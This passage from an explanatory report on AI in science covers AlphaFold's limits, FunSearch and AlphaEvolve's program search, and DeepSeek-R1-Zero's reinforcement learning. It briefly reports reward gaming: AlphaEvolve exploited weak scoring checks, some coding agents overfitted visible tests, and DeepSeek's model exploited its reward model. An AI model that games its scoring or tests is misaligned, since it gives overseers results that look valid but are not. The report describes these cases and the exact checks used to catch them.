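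People also turned the raw measurements into structures. Crystallography and electron microscopy of frozen proteins both yield a somewhat blurred map, and a researcher fits a model of the atoms to it. The resulting PDB entry often shows one sharp shape even if the protein moves. *Toward experiment-guided AlphaFold*, a paper from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, describes how researchers can use the raw data to guide AlphaFold's predictions. AlphaFold 3 alone badly mispredicted the structure of a fibril of amyloid-beta, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. When the researchers guided it with a map from electron microscopy, it produced a structure that agreed with the data.

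The measure of accuracy leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of amino acids to guard against flaws in the measured structures, but in a protein of 200 amino acids this can exclude ten that the network placed entirely wrongly. Averages over a whole protein can also hide errors in particular regions. Apple tested its SimpleFold model on whole structures, but when Lee and Porter examined the regions that change shape, they found that the model had missed the second shapes of proteins such as KaiB and Mad2.

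Which shapes researchers choose to measure directly affects AlphaFold's predictions. Many enzymes close around the molecule they act on and are open without it. *Bias in the AlphaFold3 prediction of ligand-induced domain motion in enzymes* (Yu, Bekar-Cesaretli and colleagues, 2026) compares AlphaFold 3 predictions for 82 enzymes with and without such molecules. For enzymes with more open than closed structures in the PDB, 64.8% of the predictions without the molecule were closer to the open shape. For those with more closed structures, 75.5% of the predictions without the molecule were still closed. Adding the molecule changed the predictions only moderately in both groups, but it changed them a great deal for proteins with few structures in the training set.

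This bias follows from the training objective. Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold 2 learns to produce the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure", which may not be the shape the protein takes under the conditions a user has in mind. If experimenters mostly crystallise an enzyme in its closed form, perhaps because they are looking for drugs that bind to that form, a model that imitates the PDB well will favour the closed form too. Each measurement may be accurate, but how often a shape appears in the PDB depends on what people found interesting or easy to measure.

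### Proteins with two shapes

Fold-switching proteins change more drastically than these enzymes. Part of the chain refolds, for example from helices into flat sheets, and the protein then does a different job. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4–5% of proteins do this. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 of them. For most, both shapes were probably in the training data. AlphaFold 3 found both shapes for only 7. More than 280,000 predictions from all the methods combined, including several designed to make AlphaFold 2 vary its predictions more, found both shapes for 32.

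Chakravarty and colleagues then tried seven proteins whose second shape was not in the training data and succeeded with one. The sample was small, and five of the seven were relatives of one protein, RfaH. Another is not known to switch shapes, though its measured shape differs completely from that of a close relative. Ranking predictions by confidence score made the results worse. With the most successful method, about 30% of all predictions matched neither known shape, compared with nearly 70% of the highest-ranked ones.

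RfaH provides clearer evidence of memorisation. One end of the protein forms helices when attached to the rest but folds into sheets on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of that end, with no related sequences, and it predicted helices in all 25 attempts. It had apparently learned to associate this sequence with the helices in the PDB structure of the whole protein.

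Memorisation can't account for everything, though. Lee and Porter describe how Bryant and Noé retrained the AlphaFold 2 network without the proteins' alternative shapes. The retrained network, CFold, still predicted 57% of those shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate. It failed on fold-switching proteins. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2024) reports this failure in a test on eight proteins from six families. AlphaFold seems able to apply what it learns from measurements to new movements of a familiar kind, but seldom to a second fold.

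AlphaFold 3 still has this weakness by default. *AlphaInterp* (2026) examined 46 pairs of proteins with similar sequences but regions that experiments show to fold differently. AlphaFold 3's predictions for those regions differed by 2.02 ångströms on average, compared with 9.25 for randomly chosen regions from the same pairs. But SOKENDAI's *Breaking through AlphaFold's limits to predict how proteins change shape* (2026) describes a method that adds a repulsive force between predictions, which stops AlphaFold 3 from returning to the same structure and lets it produce several shapes that the default settings rarely capture. Part of the loss can therefore be reduced by changing the sampling procedure, without changing the data.

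### Proteins altered so that they should no longer work

Another way to test what AlphaFold has learned is to alter a protein until the usual prediction should be physically wrong. Masters and colleagues did this with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. In separate tests, they replaced the 11 amino acids in contact with ATP with glycine, which removes most of the contacts; with phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky rings; and with amino acids whose properties are very different from the originals. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still mostly placed ATP in or near its usual position, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

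Masters and colleagues also ran physical simulations, which show that the glycine test is weaker evidence than the other two. ATP stayed in the unaltered pocket 61% of the time and in the glycine version 42% of the time, so predicting that it still binds there is not unreasonable. It never stayed in the other two versions. When they repeated the tests with AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein complexes, more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly kept the same position after each kind of change. They attribute this to the database search, which finds almost the same related sequences and known structures after a few mutations, so the network receives almost the same information as before.

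In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) made far larger changes. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in each of 200 proteins, choosing replacements likely to disrupt the structure. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for the average single-chain protein. With 20% replaced, its mean confidence was 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction.

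Nobody made these altered proteins, so the results show how little the predictions changed, not how often they were wrong. Whether a protein had a relative in the training set made no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that AlphaFold 3 simply recalls particular structures. The most informative test used 15 proteins in which experiments had already shown that mutations at particular places cause a switch of fold. Feldman and colleagues mutated those places, and AlphaFold 3 mostly kept predicting the original fold. One likely reason is that experimenters deposit structures of proteins that held a shape long enough to measure, so a network trained on the PDB gets very few examples of sequences that fail to fold.

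## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, where a program scores a language model's proposals

Unlike AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) pairs a language model trained by imitation with a separate program that tests everything the model writes. The model learned to code from human-written code, and its weights stay fixed during the search, so it never learns from its successes. In Sutton's terms, the model supplies variation, and the rest of the system supplies evaluation and retention. If the combination discovers something, imitation can contribute to discovery even when it can't discover anything alone.

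### How FunSearch searches for cap sets

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied FunSearch mainly to the cap set problem. Each point in this problem is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three lie on a line, meaning that no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given number of dimensions, n.

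In two dimensions there are nine points, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would complete a line, because 00 + 11 + 22 gives 33, which counts as 00. Each of the other four points would also complete a line, and four is the maximum size. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and too many possible sets to try them all, but a computer can quickly check whether a given set is a cap set and count its points.

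To use FunSearch, a person writes a scoring program and usually a skeleton, which is a program with one part left open. The skeleton for cap sets goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it completes a line with two points already chosen. The open part is the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch starts with a function that gives every point the same priority. If the skeleton then takes the points in numerical order, it selects every point with no coordinate equal to 2, which gives 256 points in eight dimensions. To get a larger set, FunSearch has to find a priority function that puts the points in a better order.

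FunSearch picks two high-scoring priority functions and puts them in a prompt, labelled versions 0 and 1, followed by the first line of an empty version 2. The language model, Google's coding model Codey, fills in version 2. FunSearch runs the skeleton with the new function and scores the resulting set. It discards code that crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and stores the rest for later prompts.

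FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, or islands, because the search would soon fill up with near-copies of the two best functions if every prompt used them. Every four hours it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Within an island it favours higher-scoring programs and, among programs with the same scores, shorter ones.

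A simplified calculation shows why returning the best programs to the prompt can help so much. Suppose a good function is ten improvements away from the first one, and the model has a one in a thousand chance of making each improvement once the earlier ones are in place. Making all ten at once would take about 10³⁰ attempts on average. If the score reveals each improvement and the next prompt contains it, the average falls to about ten thousand. This eases the exploration limit described for RLVR in The Context, and it does so without training the model. But it works only if a partial improvement raises the score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues exclude theorem proving for this reason, since it is unclear how to score an incomplete proof.

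### The cap set records

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, so a single run would probably have missed it. The paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model. Because the output was a short program and not just a list of points, the researchers could simplify it by hand into an explicit construction.

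Mathematicians also study how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. If its size in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, the best earlier results put C between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower bound by searching for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. Its first improvement, to 2.2184, came from an admissible set in 12 dimensions. The researchers noticed that the code for this set treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and found that the set had a matching symmetry. They then searched only among symmetric sets, a much smaller space, and reached 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total gain came after they noticed the symmetry.

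The record in eight dimensions still stood in November 2026, when *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) set new records in nine and eleven dimensions. The nine-dimensional set comes from an older 236-point cap set and has three layers, with 512, 80 and 512 points. Both large layers are equivalent to FunSearch's set, so mathematicians could have reached that set from a construction they already had, though apparently nobody did. The growth-rate record didn't last as long. *X-evolve* (2025), which also combines a language model with evolutionary search, raised it to 2.2203, and *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) cites another lower bound that E. Naslund announced in September 2026.

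FunSearch also improved on a standard rule for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few equal bins as possible. In the version that Romera-Paredes and colleagues used, the items arrive one at a time. The standard rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch started from best fit and found rules that choose such a bin only if the item fits very tightly. Otherwise, they usually put the item in a bin with more room, leaving a space that a later item can fill. In a simulation with 100,000 items, best fit exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, and FunSearch's rule exceeded it by 0.03%. Starting from a human solution did not limit the search to solutions of similar quality.

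### AlphaEvolve and the multiplication of matrices

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can edit whole files with hundreds of lines. It uses two of Google's general-purpose language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The prompt can include a description of the problem, relevant papers and the scores of earlier programs. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples rather than the millions FunSearch needed, so it can spend much longer testing each program.

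On many problems AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for an answer, rather than one that writes the answer down directly. It gives each candidate program the best answer so far and a fixed amount of time, perhaps 1,000 seconds, then scores the program on how much it improves that answer. A single call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of possibilities.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using this method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The small saving compounds, because each entry of a 4 × 4 matrix can itself be a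 block of a larger matrix. For matrices of size N × N, the number of operations then grows like N^2.792, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method. (Some other methods also use fewer than 49 multiplications, but they can't be repeated on blocks in this way.)

AlphaEvolve began with a standard numerical optimisation program and changed it substantially over 15 mutations. The changes included random noise to help exploration and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. The scoring program rounded the numbers to such values before checking the method, so the result is exact. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes tested, matched it for 38, and fell short on two.

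Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from other parts of mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, up from the previous record of 592.

The count of 48 still stands, and later work has made the method more useful. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) keeps the 48 multiplications and reduces the other operations, such as additions, to 204. AlphaEvolve had also cut the count for multiplying a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 5 matrix from 62 to 61, and *The Endless Exam* (2026) still listed 61 as the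 published record in September 2026.

### Successes and failures on 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of AlphaEvolve, co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems, some of them already solved. It rediscovered the best known answer to most of them, improved on several, and did worse than the published results on others. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

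One success concerned Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for an infinite family of grids. Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system, then proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. AlphaEvolve also found new constructions in four and five dimensions, but all of these improvements were to small correction terms, which matter less as the grid grows. The four-dimensional construction closely resembled one in a published paper. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, though its language models may have been trained on it.

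An experiment on a related problem, Nikodym sets, shows how much a person's advice can matter. On a two-dimensional grid of q × q points, where q is the square of a prime, the best known sets leave out about q^1.5 points. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out only about q log q, far fewer when q is large. Georgiev and colleagues ran it again and told it that q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how. It improved immediately and eventually reached the known result. AlphaEvolve's models could evidently produce the right ideas, but the search had not found them using the score alone.

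In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a complicated construction of a Nikodym set. People simplified it and found a better one, which Tao developed in a separate paper. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but is "likely not the right tool" where a problem needs a deep new insight. This limit could come from imitation, which is the source of the system's proposals, or from the scoring, because a deep idea may not raise the score until someone has worked out most of its consequences. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but the proofs that general-purpose models found in 2026 suggest that language models are not inherently limited to combining standard ideas.

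AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in the scoring. For example, if a program is supposed to check that a function is positive everywhere but tests it only at selected points, a search can find functions that pass the test without meeting the condition. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes programs that got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. An exact final check can catch many such errors. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a theoretical bound on the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices. The search used approximate decimal arithmetic, but the final verification recalculated everything in exact fractions and rounded each logarithm so that the rounding could not make the bound look better than it was.

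Practical problems seldom allow an exact check, so the score may only approximate what people want. The approximation was good when AlphaEvolve used a simulator to test candidate rules for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Once in use, the new rule it found recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, as the simulator had predicted. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports less reliable gains from four similar open-source systems. On programming contest problems, two of the four fitted their programs too closely to the visible tests at least 30% of the time. On one problem, a system raised its score on the visible tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones.

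### What the language model contributes

If scoring and selection account for all of the system's success, the language model is just a compute-heavy source of random changes. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) tests this by replacing or removing parts of FunSearch, with five runs of each version on the task of finding a particular admissible set of 3,003 vectors.

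| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One population instead of several islands | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (the model always gets the first prompt) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes to the code instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

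With five runs each, the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance, so the sizes of the incomplete sets are more informative. StarCoder found sets large enough to beat the earlier record for the growth rate. The random changes remained at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs. The researchers had tuned these changes by hand so that, in principle, the changes could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs.

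The language model was also much faster than the random changes. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, obtained figures for FunSearch's best run from DeepMind and published them in a critical review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024). The first program was 1,161 vectors short of the complete set. The best program was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548 calls. Completing the set took more than 1.7 million calls in total. The random changes needed over a million programs to get within 800 vectors of the complete set.

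Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the language model modestly, as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". Having learned from human code, it proposes much better changes to a program than random mutation would, partly because more of its code runs and partly, it seems, because its code tends to have regular structure. All three runs that completed the 12-dimensional admissible set found a symmetric one, although fewer than 1% of the complete sets are symmetric. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to symmetric programs being short and to the model's tendency to write code as people do. Imitation helped here by narrowing the search toward symmetric solutions, which were rare but short to write and easy to extend. The same tendency could be a handicap on a problem whose best solution has no short description.

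Better imitation doesn't always bring better results. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) used FunSearch to show that a known lower bound in algebra could be improved. The calls to a Mistral model cost about $10, and occasional trials of larger models showed no benefit. AlphaEvolve depends more on its models, and it did worse on matrix multiplication when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a small one. On a problem about functions, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published record for a few dollars. But the cheap model could not find the most elaborate Nikodym constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker ones added variety.

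There is less agreement about the value of repeated selection. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both did markedly worse when they always started from the same program. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two much simpler methods. One asks a model for many independent programs, and the other puts randomly chosen working programs in the next prompt, with no preference for high scores. A newer model can probably write in one attempt what Codey could reach only through many small changes. Both methods drop the evolution but still score every program and keep the best one.

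Pelleriti and colleagues give another reason not to credit every gain to new ideas. They analysed 121 runs of the open-source systems and found that the most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. They also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and let a standard optimiser adjust only the numerical settings, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. The runs had only 100 steps, far fewer than the searches that set the cap set records, so the proportions may differ in those longer searches.

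Later systems have changed both how proposals are generated and how they are checked. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lets the model learn during the search, so success on a problem changes its weights as well as its prompts. Such learning isn't always necessary, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) found new results about grids of zeros and ones with an AlphaEvolve-style search. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026), from Google DeepMind, combines teams of AI agents with formal proofs of correctness to improve algorithms for quantum computers.

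### Whether people did the essential work

People chose the cap set problem, wrote the skeleton and decided what to count. Davis argues that this leaves little for the language model to do. FunSearch never identifies the problem to the model, so even a model with superhuman mathematical ability could not use it. Davis considers discovering the symmetry the most interesting part of the project, and gives "99.99% of the credit" for it to Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper and an expert on cap sets.

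Several results support Davis. FunSearch never completed the set of 3,003 vectors without the skeleton. AlphaEvolve can start from a very simple program and usually receives a description of the problem, but Georgiev and colleagues report that it always performed much better when the user was an expert on the problem. *ThetaEvolve* notes that people have to design an "unhackable evaluator" before such a search can begin.

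But the version with random changes failed with the same problem, skeleton and score. The FunSearch team also ran 1,024 copies of a conventional solver for at least 50 hours each, with extra constraints that a mathematician had worked out by hand. The solver completed the admissible set in 11 dimensions but not the one in 12, which FunSearch completed without those constraints. The human and language model contributions were therefore each necessary but not sufficient, so dividing the credit into percentages means little.

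The kind of judgment people supplied matters more for the ceiling argument. They defined a cap set and decided that larger ones were better, but nobody had to predict which priority functions would produce them. An expert who thought a function looked absurd could not have lowered its score. Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement therefore doesn't apply to the scoring, even though people wrote the scoring program.

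FunSearch's score counted the vectors in a set but didn't measure whether the set was interesting, so the symmetry affected the score only through the set's size. Ellenberg saw that the symmetry was important when he read the code of a program that had already succeeded, and that insight led to most of the improvement in the growth rate.

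## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and whether checked answers teach new abilities

Unlike FunSearch's language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from its own successes. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which describes the system in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gave a base model problems with known answers and rewarded it for getting them right. The company used no human ratings and skipped the usual fine-tuning on example solutions, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored. R1-Zero therefore resembles AlphaGo Zero, except that it started from a network trained on mostly human-written text instead of from random play.

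The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used a fixed template to instruct the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each between tags. A program then gave two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for keeping to the format. It checked mathematics answers against reference answers and programming answers by running tests. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, lists 26,000 mathematics questions, along with others on programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check.

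### How right and wrong answers become an update

For each question, the model writes 16 answers. Training then compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes the text of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the rewards without the format reward have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so the update favors a rare right answer more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

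The advantage applies to the answer as a whole, so a lucky guess is reinforced as much as a sound argument. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these updates, each on 32 questions. It used a small KL penalty but replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't keep the model close to the base model for long.

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a number. On the 2024 problems, the model's accuracy with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human contestant. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, while "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about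 step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy that the model developed without instruction. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and it attributes a jump in both length and accuracy to that change.

Only the later training lacked example reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's data contained a good deal of worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, it applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The result scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally tuned version, so reasoning borrowed from OpenAI's reasoning models can't explain the whole effect. Two other small models that DeepSeek tried early on did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

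### The price of readable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for the public, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This reward reflects a human preference and doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so its effect on accuracy directly measures how much accuracy the model loses by satisfying that preference.

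DeepSeek measured the language reward's effects in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions, rather than in R1 itself. The reward kept the model's reasoning in one language, whereas without it the model increasingly mixed languages as training continued. Accuracy on AIME was comparable either way, but the reward slightly lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. DeepSeek accepted the lower score because people could read the output.

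The loss was small, perhaps because the preference was only about the form of the reasoning. A rater can dislike reasoning that mixes languages and still value every idea in it. This experiment doesn't test Silver and Sutton's argument, which is about raters who give good ideas low scores.

The language reward was one of several concessions to human readers in R1. DeepSeek first had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the correct, legible solutions. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on these examples, applied reinforcement learning with the language reward, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with reinforcement learning that included human preferences. The table gives scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics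 olympiad, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a series of programming contests. In AlpacaEval, another language model chooses between answers.

| Test | R1-Zero | Readable examples | Reinforcement learning with language reward | Second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
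| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (% preferred) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The model in the second column is the base model trained to imitate a few thousand edited solutions, not a retrained R1-Zero, so the drop from 77.9 to 59.0 on AIME doesn't show that human style did damage. The base model scored about 15.6% before this training. Imitation therefore produced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning had, with a small fraction of the compute. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small number of examples.

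The final R1 beats R1-Zero on AIME and by a wide margin in programming contests, but is 9.3 points worse on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points worse on GPQA. Training on human preferences may have caused some of those drops, but the two models also differ in their data and in the length of each training stage, so we can't tell from the table how much. DeepSeek did find that the model learned to exploit the reward model when trained on it for too long, so the company used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps.

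### What pass@k measures

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% shows how much more often the model succeeds at its first attempt. It doesn't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems if it had been allowed hundreds of attempts. To find out, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

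pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. (In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.)

Suppose a base model solves each problem in 1% of its attempts, and a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

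| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 16 | 15% | 60% |
| 64 | 47% | 60% |
| 128 | 72% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at the 92nd attempt. The trained model is far better for someone who needs one answer, but a mathematician with a proof checker and plenty of computing power might prefer the base model, since the checker can pick out a correct proof among many failures. Searches for new results often sample many candidates and check them (FunSearch used about a million samples), so pass@k at large k comes closer to measuring potential for discovery than the usual accuracy score does.

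A score of zero at large k also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If all 256 attempts fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by a standard statistical rule that divides 3 by the number of attempts.

### Base models ahead at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to challenge the idea that RLVR teaches new reasoning. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base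 model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and failed on four that the starting model had solved.

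A wrong argument can end in the right number, especially over hundreds of attempts. To check whether the base models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for five of the six they could judge on AIME. Programming problems, where guessing is close to impossible, gave similar results.

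Yue and colleagues also followed one training run on 2,000 competition problems, testing it both on those problems and on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

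The last 300 steps added 16 points of first-attempt accuracy on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, which suggests that the model was partly memorising. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, an easier test, and three of the six did on the new competition problems. No algorithm differed from the base model by more than 2.1 points on either test, so they were roughly tied with it at large k.

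Other work supports their finding that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts. The paper also found that much of the benefit of a short training run was better formatting, though 2,000 further steps raised accuracy, measured separately from format, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

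Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to weak exploration. They argue that a Go program can start from random play, but a language model has so many possible texts to choose from that it needs its earlier training to reach any correct answers. That training also confines the model, because almost any text that departs from familiar patterns is nonsense and earns no reward. They tried simple remedies, and taking 32 samples per question instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty left first-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's recovered only part of the loss, so reduced variety isn't the whole explanation.

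### Longer training

One reply is that these runs were too short. NVIDIA reports that additional training steps with its Prolonged Reinforcement Learning method (ProRL, 2025) could widen the range of problems a model can solve, although the gains eventually levelled off. A follow-up, BroRL, takes more samples per question instead.

Both approaches address the problem of groups in which every answer is wrong. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has no correct one in 85% of cases, while a group of 500 has none in less than 1% of cases. Longer training helps less directly. A question that yields no correct answers in the first week may yield one in the third, because the model has become better at related questions.

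*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that ProRL's gains came on tasks where the base model was poor, specifically a kind of two-dimensional letter puzzle, and that large, mixed training sets make it hard to see how a model finds a new strategy. It therefore isolates one family of synthetic puzzles, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles completely in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. The 12,800 failures imply that the starting model's average success rate was below about 0.02%, so the improvement is hard to describe as making familiar solutions more frequent. This result is the clearest counterexample to a general claim that RLVR can't go beyond the base model. However, the puzzles share a structure, and a model that learns how to solve one has probably learned how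 to solve most of the others. Staging can help at the start if an early stage gives credit for partial solutions, because answers that all fail can then still receive different rewards.

### New skills from practice on single steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how practice on easy problems could make hard ones solvable. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model could already do each step some of the time, but it now sometimes solves a problem that it almost never solved before.

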